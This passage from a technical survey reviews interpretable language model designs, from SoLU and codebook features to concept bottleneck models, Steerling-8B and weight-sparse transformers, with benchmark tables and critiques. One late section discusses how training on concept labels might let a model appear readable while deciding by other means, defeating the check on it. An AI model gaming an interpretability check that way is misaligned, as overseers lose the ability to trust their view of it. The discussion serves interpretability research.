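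By itself, this change made the models perform like ordinary ones that were 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by adding a LayerNorm, a standard step that rescales a layer's values, after each SoLU. They trained models with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion weights, and each performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. The SoLU models also scored about the same as ordinary ones on HellaSwag and on the science questions of OpenBookQA, but did better on arithmetic and worse on trivia.

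To measure readability, some of the paper's authors spent a minute or two on each of 660 neurons without knowing which model it came from. They looked at passages that strongly activated the neuron and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. One neuron responded to numbers only when they counted people. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could be chance.

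The LayerNorm also seems to undo part of the improvement. SoLU shrinks features spread over many neurons, but a LayerNorm enlarges the whole vector again if all its values are small. To check this, one author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, the weak activations were much more often about something else. Elhage and colleagues conclude that SoLU makes some features easier to read while hiding others, and that someone who looked only at the neurons could wrongly believe they had seen everything. In terms of Madsen and colleagues' definition, the labels lack coverage.

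The authors later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. Examples that activate a neuron strongly don't show what it does when it is weakly active, and a design that makes the strongest activations look easy to interpret can leave the weaker ones as mixed as before. The 60% is therefore best read as the share of neurons with a recognisable main feature.

### Codebook Features

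Weak activations can't carry hidden information if every unit is either fully on or off. In *Codebook Features* (2023), Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman modified existing language models to work this way. A transformer layer usually contains several attention operations, called heads, that run side by side. After each head or each feed-forward part, they inserted a codebook, a list of learned vectors called codes. The model compares the output vector a with every code, picks the k codes that point in the most similar directions, and passes on their sum instead of a. It discards the size of a and how similar a is to each code.

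The choice of codes has no useful gradient, so among the codes, training updates only those the model picked. The researchers fine-tuned the whole network along with the codes. Training only the codes gave much worse results.

They first tested the method on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, because they knew which features the network had to track. Each feed-forward layer had 128 neurons, but the codes represented 686 combinations of a state and a digit, as well as the states themselves. When a code for a state was active, the machine was in that state 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron for each state. Replacing the codes for one state with those for another made the model predict as if the machine were in the second state, so the codes were part of the computation. But this network used a single code per codebook, and only 63.7% of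 the moves it generated were valid, compared with 96.8% for the original network. With 128 codes at a time, this rose to 95.8%, but a reader would have to interpret 128 codes at every step.

The same trade-off appeared in a language model with 410 million weights. The table gives results on Wikipedia articles.

| | Loss | Next token correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 410M model, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.5 |
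| with attention codebooks, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.4 |
| with attention codebooks, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.7 |
| with feed-forward codebooks, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.5 |
| 160M model, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.8 |

With eight codes per head, the 410M model performed about as well as an ordinary model less than half its size. Tamkin and colleagues call the performance loss modest, which seems generous for the version they interpreted. That version had codebooks only on its attention heads, so its feed-forward layers were as opaque as before.

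The codes do let people control the model. Some stay active through most of a passage on one topic, and switching on the codes for football raised the share of generated texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%. Others are harder to interpret. In a model trained on children's stories, a code for fighting might activate on the word "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it, perhaps because the network stores information about a word at the positions of neighbouring words. Meister and colleagues had found the same kind of mixing in their study of sparse attention. A full explanation of one token would also involve thousands of codes, since there are eight for every head in 24 layers.

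### Backpack models

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, made the last step of the computation readable and left the rest to an ordinary transformer. Their model gives each word 16 "sense vectors", which are the same in every text. It represents the text at position i by a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the words so far:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

Here C(xⱼ)ₗ is the l-th sense vector of word j, and αₗᵢⱼ is its non-negative weight. The logits for the next token are a linear function of oᵢ, so each sense vector contributes separately to every logit. Suppose one sense of "nurse" gives "she" a score of 3, and its weight in some sentence is 0.5. That sense then adds 1.5 to the logit for "she", and removing it lowers the logit by exactly that amount. The weight may be different in another sentence, but the score stays at 3.

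A word's senses favour different next words and do not correspond to dictionary meanings. For "science", one sense favours words such as "fiction" and "denial", another "replication" and "citation", and a third "settled". For many job names, sense 10 held gender stereotypes. On prompts such as "My CEO said that", the model assigned one of "he" and "she" 4.34 times the probability of the other on average. Setting sense 10 to zero reduced this ratio to 2.88, and tuning the reduction for each job brought it to 2.16. A similar correction to an ordinary transformer's word vectors only lowered its ratio from 7.02 to 6.72.

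Hewitt and colleagues compared the Backpack with a transformer of 124 million weights, the same size as the smallest GPT-2. They trained both on 52 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity in the table is e to the power of the average loss, so lower is better.

| | Backpack, 170M | Transformer, 124M |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web text | 20.1 | 20.2 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia | 40.9 | 42.2 |
| LAMBADA, predictions that need distant context (%) | 37.5 | 34.9 |
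| BLiMP, grammar (%) | 76.3 | 81.9 |

The Backpack matched the 124M transformer's loss but needed 46 million more weights, because it contains a transformer of the same size that computes the α values. Nobody compared it with an ordinary transformer of 170M weights, which would probably have done better than the 124M one. The Backpack's perplexity advantage over a matching transformer also shrank with size, from 2.9 points for the smallest model to 1.0 for the middle one and 0.1 for the largest. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they give little reason to expect an advantage in larger models, and Hewitt and colleagues say they don't know whether the design will scale.

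A reader can inspect what each sense in a Backpack contributes, but not why it has its weight. In natural language inference, a sum with fixed weights can't get all four of the earlier asleep-and-awake pairs right. A Backpack could, because its weights depend on the whole text, but the comparison of the two sentences would then happen in the opaque transformer that computes those weights. Hewitt and colleagues did not fine-tune their models on other tasks, so this is untested. They say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable and that they believe no architecture is.

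### Transformers that turn into programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, went furthest in making every step readable. They restricted a small transformer so that a program can convert it into Python code that computes exactly the same thing.

An ordinary transformer adds every layer's output to the same vector, so the outputs are mixed together. In a Transformer Program, the vector consists of separate blocks, each holding one named variable, such as the current token or its position. Each attention head reads particular variables and writes its result into a new block. It attends only to the nearest token that matches under an explicit rule, which pairs each value of one variable with one value of another. The feed-forward layers are lookup tables.

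One of these models learned to continue sequences such as "a 3 b 1 a", where the right answer is the number that followed "a" before:

1. The first head copies the previous token into a new variable at every position. At the position of the "3", this variable is "a".
2. At the final "a", the second head looks for a position where the new variable is also "a". It finds the "3".
3. The head copies the "3", which becomes the prediction.

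In the Python version, a few "if" statements express each rule, and a programmer can stop the program at any line to see the value of every variable.

Choices such as which variable to read have no gradient, so the programs are trained with the same Gumbel-softmax trick as some of the word selectors. Training starts with soft mixtures of the options and gradually sharpens them, and the final program keeps the most likely option for each choice. Friedman and colleagues report that the programs perform on par with standard transformers of similar size on simple algorithmic tasks, finding names in text and text classification.

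These models are small, though. For real text, they describe each word by several learned categories, and a person has to guess what a category means from the words in it, much as with SPINE's dimensions. The code also grows with the network. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads, like the smallest GPT-2, would have 146 variables from the heads and the input alone.

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) retested the method on nine algorithmic tasks and found that accuracy can fall as the soft choices become discrete. Some programs got every sampled test sequence right, but a closer check found inputs on which they failed. The second finding arguably favours the method, because a person can trace such an error to particular lines of code, while the same flaw would be much harder to find in an ordinary transformer with a perfect score.

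### More neurons for the same computation

All these designs gain readability by restricting what a network of a given size can do. In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues suggested a way to avoid some of this loss. Superposition reduces the number of neurons a model needs, but the practical limit is computation. An ordinary network does the arithmetic for every neuron on every token, even for neurons that are rarely needed. If inactive neurons required no computation, splitting a polysemantic neuron into several single-purpose ones would take no more computation than keeping it.

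A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token. The model can therefore skip neurons for German text when it processes French. Companies already use this design to save computation, but their routers are designed mostly to spread the work evenly, so an expert may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

In their survey, Gao and colleagues describe two designs from 2025 that adapt the mixture-of-experts architecture to make it more readable. MoE-X uses ReLU inside the experts, so many neurons are exactly zero even in the chosen experts. MONET makes the experts so small and numerous that each might hold a single feature. It builds hundreds of thousands of experts from a much smaller set of parts. For example, pairing each of 500 first halves with each of 500 second halves would make 250,000 experts from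 1,000 stored parts.

Having so many experts makes the router harder to train, because it may send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others almost unused. The survey also lists MONET among the designs tested only at small or moderate scale. Even if every expert had one meaning, the router's choice would still need an explanation, as the α weights do in a Backpack.

### B-cos language models

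B-cos networks don't try to give neurons a meaning. Their aim is to show exactly how much each part of the input contributed to the output. An ordinary neuron multiplies its input x by a weight vector w, which gives the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit scales w to length 1 and raises the size of the cosine to a power B:

output = ‖x‖ × |cos|ᴮ × (the sign of cos)

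If x has length 10 and B is 2, a cosine of 0.9 gives an output of 8.1, compared with 9 for an ordinary neuron with a weight vector of length 1. A cosine of 0.1 gives 0.1 instead of 1. A unit's weight vector therefore has to point in nearly the same direction as its input to produce a large output, and training pushes the weights towards the patterns that matter for the task.

The formula also equals |cos|ᴮ⁻¹ times an ordinary weighted sum. For any one text, the cosines are fixed numbers, so each unit is a weighted sum of its inputs. Multiplying these weights through the layers gives each input's contribution to the answer, calculated from the model itself rather than from a separate approximation.

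Researchers first used B-cos networks for images, and in 2025 they extended the idea to pretrained language models by replacing the models' ordinary transformations and then fine-tuning them. The resulting B-cos language models give more faithful explanations, according to Gao and colleagues. But their weights are different for every text, so there is no fixed table of coefficients like Emb-GAM's. A reader can learn that "not" and "good" both lowered the score in one review, but not how the network combined them.

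### Sparse autoencoders

The main rival to all these redesigns leaves the language model alone. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite a trained model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, the method that researchers had earlier applied to word vectors. The hope is that the dictionary separates the features that the model has stored in superposition. In the usual version, described by Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, the autoencoder turns an internal vector x into a longer, sparse vector z and then into a reconstruction x̂:

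z = ReLU(W₁(x − c) + d)

x̂ = W₂z + c

W₁, W₂, c and d are learned, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error and keeps z sparse with either an L1 penalty or a top-k rule.

The autoencoder doesn't reduce the language model's accuracy, which is a large advantage over SoLU without its LayerNorm or a tight codebook. But it is a post-hoc explanation. The model computes its answer from x and doesn't use z, and x̂ never matches x perfectly. A reader can also have to interpret many features. Yao and colleagues let the number vary with the difficulty of the text, and it ranged from 103 to 394 per vector.

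It is also unclear how many of the features belong to the model and how many are products of the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists known problems that include duplicate features and features that change when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start. Korznikov and others (2026) found that random baselines match trained sparse autoencoders on some measures, so a good score on those measures is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the language model uses.

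## Language models that predict through named concepts, 2020 to 2026

A sparse autoencoder finds features in a trained model, and people name them afterwards. To build a concept bottleneck model, researchers instead choose named concepts first and then train a network to predict from them. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced these models in 2020 for classification. In 2026 Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights that writes text using more than 33,000 named concepts.

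### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model turns the input into a list of concept scores, then predicts the answer from those scores alone. The Text Bottleneck Models of 2023 work this way, with GPT-4 computing the scores. In Koh's design, a network learns to compute them from examples labeled with both the answer and the concepts. A restaurant review might have the answer "four stars" and the concepts "good food" and "slow service". Separate losses measure errors in the concepts and the answer. According to Madsen and colleagues, the step from scores to answer was originally linear, so the answer was a weighted sum of the scores and a reader could see what each concept added.

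Nothing outside the list of concepts can affect the answer. If the list covers food, service, noise and ambiance, the model cannot use a complaint about prices. According to Gao and colleagues, this is why strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy.

Training can get around the limit through leakage, which Anita Mahinpei and colleagues described in 2021. Suppose the food score runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 4 in the final sum. For a review that praises the food but complains about the prices, the network could lower the food score from 0.95 to 0.85, which takes 0.4 off the predicted rating. Both scores still mean "good food", and the concept loss rises by only 0.11. The food score then carries information about prices, even though it is named only for food.

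Koh's remedy was to train the two parts separately. The first part learns only from the concept labels, so errors in the answer can't change the concept scores. But the second part learns from the correct concepts, so it is never trained on the imperfect scores it will get in use.

### An unnamed side channel

Mahinpei and colleagues, and later Marton Havasi and colleagues, recovered some of the lost accuracy by adding a side channel. The second part of the model receives the concept scores c and an unnamed vector z, so information that no named concept covers, such as a complaint about prices, can still reach the answer through z. However, the model could come to rely on z for everything, and the named concepts would then hardly affect its answer. Training therefore has to encourage the model to rely on c.

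CB-LLMs (ICLR 2025) applied this design to large language models. During training, an adversarial classifier tries to detect the named concepts from z, and the model is rewarded for making the classifier fail. If the classifier can't find "good food" in z, that information has to pass through the named concept. ChatGPT supplied the concepts for tasks such as classifying the sentiment of film and Yelp reviews or the topics of news articles. Madsen and colleagues consider such lists good but far too narrow for a general language model. The adversarial training also removes only the listed concepts from z, which can still carry other information.

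CoCoMix, also from 2025, takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder instead of a human-written list. During pretraining, the model learns to predict these concepts as well as the next token, and inserts the predicted concepts among its ordinary internal vectors. People can change the concepts to steer the text. But the ordinary vectors also feed into the output, and how meaningful the concepts are depends on the autoencoder's features.

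### A subnetwork for each concept

A concept bottleneck leaves the network below it uninterpretable. In *Sparsity-Guided Holistic Explanation for LLMs with Interpretable Inference-Time Intervention*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to assign a part of that network to each concept. Their SparseCBM starts from a pretrained model such as BERT with a bottleneck on top. They trained both parts together because this gave much better accuracy than training them separately. They weighted the concept loss five times as heavily as the answer loss.

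They then made a separate copy of the network's connections for each concept and set most of the weights in it to zero. To choose which weights to remove, they estimated how much the loss would rise:

½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

Here Δθ is the change in the weights, and H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The formula omits the loss's slope because training has already brought it close to zero. With four concepts, each subnetwork keeps at most a quarter of the weights. Each subnetwork computes one concept score for a review, and a linear formula combines the scores to classify the review.

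Tan and colleagues tested SparseCBM on two tasks:

- CEBaB, which asks for the star rating of a restaurant review, with food, ambiance, service and noise as concepts and 1,685 test reviews;
- IMDB-C, which asks whether a film review is positive, with acting, storyline, emotion and cinematography as concepts and only 50 test reviews.

In the reported results, SparseCBM was slightly less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning and could match or beat a bottleneck model that kept all its weights. GPT-4, prompted without training on the tasks, did clearly worse, getting 51.3% of the CEBaB ratings and 71.4% of the IMDB-C labels right. IMDB-C has only 50 test reviews, so an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 6 points, which is too large to detect a small loss of accuracy. CEBaB is large enough to be informative, but it is also a sentiment task, and readable models already did well on those.

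The subnetworks make the model only a little easier to understand. They show which weights contribute to the "food" score, but not what those weights do, and a quarter of BERT's weights is still more than 27 million. The subnetworks also overlap, so one weight can contribute to the scores for several concepts.

Named concepts are more useful for correcting a model's mistakes. When the model gets a concept wrong, a program can switch off the 1% of weights that matter least to that concept and switch on another 1% that matter more. This raised accuracy on the CEBaB reviews, and the model kept what it had learned for later reviews. But the program needs the correct concept label, so the higher scores don't measure the model's accuracy without that help.

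### Steerling-8B and its 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B in February 2026 and a technical report by Madsen and colleagues in June. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model trained to predict randomly hidden tokens. To write, it starts with a block of 64 hidden tokens, fills in the one it is most confident about, and repeats this until the block is complete. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because the model learns to handle missing tokens. Researchers can then measure a prompt word's influence by comparing it with a blank, without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

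No existing list of concepts covered everything a general language model might write about, so Guide Labs built one with other models:

1. A Mistral model with 24 billion weights tagged 44 million short passages. This produced about 14 million distinct tags.
2. A program sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning and discarded the incoherent ones. The Mistral model named the rest, and a program merged near-duplicates such as two names for the same idea. About 33,600 concepts remained.
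3. Guide Labs added lists of tones, demographic groups and topics related to AI alignment, for a total of 33,732 concepts.
4. A smaller model learned to assign the concepts and labelled all 11 billion passages of the training text.

The concepts range from broad subjects such as politics to narrow ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting. The labels are fairly loose. A language model rated the relevance of the smaller model's labels to new passages at an average of 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5. Madsen and colleagues counted a rating of 2, meaning the concept was at least minimally present, as a success.

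### The sum behind each logit

Steerling-8B's main network is a transformer with 32 layers. It produces a vector h at each position, and an ordinary model would compute the logits directly from h. Steerling-8B first rewrites h as a sum of three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The model has 33,732 known concepts, which are named, and another 101,196 unknown concepts, which it learns without labels. Each concept has a fixed vector, which the model multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1 that depends on the text. The finished model sums these scaled vectors for only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones. The remainder is h minus this sum.

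Each logit is a linear function of h, so each part makes its own contribution to the logit. Suppose the vectors have two numbers instead of 4,096, and the stored vector for the token "goal" is (2, 1):

| Part | Activation | Vector | Activation × vector | Contribution to the logit of "goal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept "football" | 0.9 | (1.0, 0.2) | (0.90, 0.18) | 1.98 |
| Known concept "formal tone" | 0.5 | (−0.4, 0.6) | (−0.20, 0.30) | −0.10 |
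| An unknown concept | 0.5 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.30, 0.20) | 0.80 |
| Remainder | – | – | (0.20, 0.12) | 0.52 |
| Total | | | (1.20, 0.80) | 3.20 |

Removing "football" and keeping the other parts fixed lowers the logit by exactly 1.98. For changes of this kind, the sum therefore perfectly meets the agreement condition, one of five that Madsen and colleagues set for an interpretable model.

But the sum would be exact with any concepts, because the program computes the remainder by subtracting the concepts from h. Anyone could split an opaque model's vector into "football" and a remainder in the same way. If someone removed "football" and recomputed the remainder, the remainder would include its (0.90, 0.18), and the logit would stay at 3.20. The sum is a useful explanation only if the concepts carry most of the information and their names are right.

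### Four losses

Training tries to ensure both by minimising the sum of four losses:

- the language-modelling loss, which measures errors in predicting the hidden tokens;
- the concept loss, which compares the known concepts with the machine-made labels;
- the reconstruction loss, which trains the unknown concepts to match what is left of h after subtracting the correct known concepts, so that the remainder shrinks;
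- the independence loss, which penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that they don't store the same information twice.

Because the concept labels apply to a whole passage rather than to single tokens, the concept loss uses the probability that a concept appears at least once among the passage's hidden tokens. This probability is 1 minus the product of (1 − activation) over those tokens, so a single token with a high activation is enough to make it high. For example, activations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.84.

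To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues used a gradual version of Koh's remedy. At the start of training, they always replaced the predicted known concepts in the sum with the correct ones. The rate of replacement later fell to half and reached zero only during mid-training, a shorter run at the end. They also dropped the remainder at random, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% in mid-training, to keep the model from depending on it too much.

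A test on a smaller model suggests that the gradual schedule was necessary. When the share of correct concepts fell to zero early in pretraining, accuracy didn't change, but the match between the concepts' vectors and their names stalled at about 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, instead of rising to 3.7. A loss that rewards correct labels evidently doesn't guarantee that a concept's vector will match its name. In Steerling-8B, the match was still 3.77 after mid-training.

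### How much the named concepts contribute

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage by adding up the absolute values of the three contributions to a logit and computing the share that comes from concepts. In the "goal" example, the known concepts contribute 1.88, the unknown ones 0.80 and the remainder 0.52, so coverage is 2.68 out of 3.20, or 84%. Steerling-8B's average coverage was 87.6% after mid-training.

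That figure includes unknown concepts, which start out unnamed. In the "goal" example, the known concepts alone account for only 59%. For Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues report only the combined figure, as does the release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), which put it at over 84%. The known share could be much lower, since 128 of the 160 concepts in each sum are unknown. In another test on the smaller model, storing the unknown concepts' vectors in full instead of in compressed form raised the combined share from about 80% to 90%, although the list of known concepts stayed the same.

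Contributions that cancel out also raise the share. If the known concepts add 5 to a logit, the unknown ones subtract 4.9 and the remainder adds 1, the concepts' share is 91%, even though the remainder accounts for 1 of the logit's total of 1.1.

Guide Labs ran a more direct test by removing the remainder and measuring accuracy, which changed only slightly on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that most of the finished model's knowledge isn't in the remainder. The smaller model did much worse when Madsen and colleagues trained it without a remainder from the start, scoring about 31% on HellaSwag instead of 36%. The remainder may therefore matter more for learning than for the finished model's predictions. Neither test removed the unknown concepts, so neither measured how well the models would do with named concepts alone.

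### Are the names right?

Guide Labs showed annotators only the words most typical of the passages labelled with each of 100 concepts, and asked whether the words formed a recognisable concept. The annotators found a clear concept in 55% of cases and an incoherent list in 17%. A second test compared machine-made names for 34 concepts with names that other annotators had written. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how well a name fitted the words, the machine-made names averaged 3.98 and the human ones 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less.

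The Mistral model that named the concepts can evidently name a group of passages about as well as a person can. But the annotators judged words from the training text, not what Steerling-8B had learned. To check that, Madsen and colleagues listed the tokens whose logits each concept raises the most and used the same Mistral model to compare them with the concept's name. The average score was 3.77 out of 5, as mentioned above. A 4 means that most of the tokens fit and a 3 means that many are off-topic, so a typical name is roughly right but incomplete.

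A concept's name can leave out some of its effects. The vector for "academic and commercial publishing" raises the logits of words about publishing, but it also lowers those of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Subtracting the vector to suppress talk of publishing would make these unrelated words more likely, so Guide Labs suppresses only the tokens whose logits a concept raises.

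The concept loss of 0.002 is little evidence that the model detects concepts well, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. The smaller model assigned about eight concepts to each passage in its test. At that rate, giving every concept the same low probability would result in a loss of about 0.0023. Guide Labs also reports a more informative figure, an AUC of 0.962 for Steerling-8B's detection of known concepts. This means the model usually ranks passages with a concept above those without it, although the passages were classified using machine-made labels.

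### Steering with concepts

If a concept does what its name suggests, increasing it should change the text to match. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding each concept's vector to h and to the vectors in several lower layers. The exact sum doesn't give the effect of this change, because later layers process the added vector. A language model then gave each text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how clearly the concept appeared and one for how well written the text was.

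| | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After pretraining, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pretraining, about a third of the concepts didn't become active however strongly the researchers added their vectors. The model failed the validity condition, which requires training to prepare it for such changes, because pretraining had never included them. The researchers therefore trained the model to respond to the vectors during mid-training. Steering then expressed the concepts more strongly, but its overall score was only about the same as that of describing the concept in the prompt. Steering works, but its practical advantage is small so far because any language model can follow a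 prompt.

### Scores against opaque models

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size before instruction tuning. The tests are HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA (everyday physical knowledge), MMLU (exam questions), ARC-C (school science) and two mathematics tests. Scores are percentages. The compute column shows each model's training compute relative to Steerling-8B's and comes from Madsen and colleagues' summary of the report.

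| | Compute | Average | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-C | MMLU | Math | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 64.2 | 70.3 | 75.9 | 52.3 | 46.4 | 8.0 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2× | 48.2 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 79.1 | 46.3 | 45.9 | 4.3 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2× | 49.3 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 79.2 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 6.0 | 17.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2× | 61.8 | 74.8 | 70.5 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 65.9 | 31.4 | 70.3 |
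| OLMo 2 7B | 4× | 67.3 | 77.2 | 83.8 | 80.1 | 79.8 | 63.7 | 19.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5× | 60.4 | 72.3 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 53.2 | 64.3 | 24.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16× | 60.0 | 77.3 | 79.1 | 80.6 | 53.1 | 65.4 | 16.0 | 48.7 |

The six peers average 57.8%, so Steerling-8B is about 6 points, or 11%, behind. It beat LLaMA2 and DeepSeek but trailed LLaDA by 10 points, and all three had about the same budget. Madsen and colleagues' description of it as ahead of the models with comparable budgets is therefore true of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek but not LLaDA. LLaDA is also the closest match to Steerling-8B in design, because both are diffusion models.

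Steerling-8B leads LLaMA2 and DeepSeek because of its mathematics scores. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.0% to 44.4% during mid-training, which included about 16 billion tokens of mathematics. On the five other tests, it averages 61.8%, the lowest of the seven models, compared with 64.0% for LLaMA2 and 64.3% for DeepSeek.

Steerling-8B is weak on the two commonsense tests most closely connected to earlier readable models. It has the lowest HellaSwag score, although LLaDA is only 0.2 points ahead. On WinoGrande, it scores 14 points above the 50% expected from guessing, while the other models score 21 to 27 points above that baseline.

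Besides the smaller compute budget, a mistake in pretraining probably explains some of the gap. Madsen and colleagues hid more and more tokens during training, until the model had too little text to learn from. Its MMLU score peaked around the middle of pretraining and then fell by about a quarter. Mid-training reversed the decline, but a better schedule for hiding tokens might have produced a stronger model from the start.

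Instruction tuning did not close the gap between Steerling-8B and comparable models. On six tests, the tuned Steerling-8B averaged 33.6%, while five comparable tuned models had a mean of 45.4%, with individual averages ranging from 27.9% to 55.4%.

### The comparison at equal compute

To isolate the cost of readability, Madsen and colleagues compared small models with and without concepts on the same budget. They used two kinds, ordinary next-token models and diffusion models. For each kind, they chose four compute budgets and trained four to six model sizes on each, giving the smaller models more text so that every model used about the same compute. The count included the concept module's own arithmetic. They drew a curve through the losses to find the best one for each budget, then measured how quickly it fell as the budget grew:

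| | Drop in loss with 10 times the compute, no concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token models | 13% | 15% |
| Diffusion models | 11% | 15% |

Madsen and colleagues attribute the faster improvement of the models with concepts, which appear set to overtake the others, to a bias in the comparison. The list of concepts has the same length for every model, so the concept module takes up a larger share of a small model. It accounts for 89% of the weights in the smallest network, which has 9.2 million weights without the module and 82.8 million with it, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Small models therefore have an unusually high loss. As models grow, the module's share shrinks, and the loss falls faster than it would from extra compute alone.

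The same bias makes the curves unreliable for predicting the loss of larger models. The fitted formula includes a limit that the loss would approach with unlimited compute. For next-token models, this limit is 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them, which implausibly implies that adding a restriction improves the best possible model. The 90% interval for the second figure runs from 0.49 to 1.59, so the data barely determine it. For Steerling-8B, the formula predicted a loss of 2.61 and a simpler one with no limit predicted 2.25, but the actual loss was 2.72.

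Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability carries a small performance penalty that stays fixed as models scale. The small models support the claim that the penalty doesn't grow over the range they cover, but the largest compute budget was only 17 times the smallest for models without concepts and 31 times for those with them. Steerling-8B used about 250 times more compute than the largest of these budgets. It has no equivalent model without concepts to compare it with, so nobody has measured the concept module's penalty at 8 billion weights.

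The measures of readability also improved with compute. Larger models relied more on concepts and less on the remainder, and their concepts matched their names better. Steerling-8B continued the trend but fell slightly short on both measures, with a concept share of 0.876 (predicted 0.915) and a name-match score of 3.77 (predicted 3.87).

### Could the model only look readable?

Soon after the release, a user of the forum LessWrong raised a more basic objection in a post also titled *Steerling-8B*. The concept loss rewards the model for producing activations that match the labels, so a model might learn to produce them while making its decisions in some other way. The post links this to what some AI safety researchers call "the most forbidden technique", which is training a model on the same signal that people use to check it. The signal may then look good even when it doesn't reflect how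 the model makes its decisions.

The exact sum partly answers this objection, because a concept's vector, unlike a probe, helps to produce the logit. If "football" contributes 1.98 to the logit of "goal", removing it while keeping the rest fixed lowers the logit by 1.98. Dropping the remainder has only a small effect, which also suggests that concepts account for much of the prediction at this last step.

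A concept can contribute to a word's logit without being the reason the model predicts that word. The main network's lower layers might already determine that the next word is "goal" and encode this in h. "Football" would then become active because h already encodes "goal". Its contribution to the logit would be real, but it would describe the prediction instead of explaining it. Removing both the unknown concepts and the remainder would show how well the model performs with named concepts alone, but even a good score wouldn't show how the network determines which concepts to activate.

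This matters most for questions that need reasoning, because the named concepts mostly describe topics. In one WinoGrande question, Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so "he" had less time to get ready for school. A concept such as "morning routines" fits both boys equally well, so it can't explain why the model picks Robert. Something in h has to favour one name over the other, and the model produces it by comparing the two times within the 32 layers that nobody can read.

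## Transformers with few connections or few active neurons, 2025 to 2026

The 32 layers that compute Steerling-8B's concepts form an ordinary transformer. Researchers have tried two ways to make such layers readable. Some set nearly all the weights to zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections to trace. Others keep the weights but allow only a few neurons to be active on any token.

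### Keeping one weight in a thousand

For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers trained small transformers, similar in design to GPT-2, on Python code that GPT-4 models had written. Each training step had two parts:

1. The program adjusted every weight in the usual way, including those at zero.
2. In each weight matrix, it kept the weights furthest from zero and set the rest to zero.

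If a matrix with the weights 0.8, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.02 were limited to two nonzero weights, 0.8 and −0.5 would remain because they are furthest from zero, and the other two would become zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later adjustment moves it further from zero than one of the remaining weights.

Over the first half of training, the program gradually reduced the share of weights it kept, from all of them to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The researchers also tried a smooth version of the L0 penalty, with random gates much like HardKuma's. This version gave slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity, and a strong penalty often switched off every weight in the model.

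One part of the model stayed dense, meaning most of its weights were not zero. This part was a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current token. Every entry has an obvious meaning, and the table stores which tokens often follow each other so that the sparse weights don't have to.

Among models of the same total size, those with fewer non-zero weights were easier to interpret but had a higher loss. Widening a model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both interpretability and loss. A wider model has more possible positions for the same number of connections, and fewer connections per neuron.

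### How the model closes a string

In Python, a string that starts with a double quote must end with one, and likewise for single quotes. One of the sparse models does this almost perfectly with a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 connections. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to a token's vector. The circuit works as follows:

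1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quote. A second neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's value to find the opening quote.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value from there to the last token.
4. A positive value raises the logit of the closing double quote, and a negative value raises that of the single quote.

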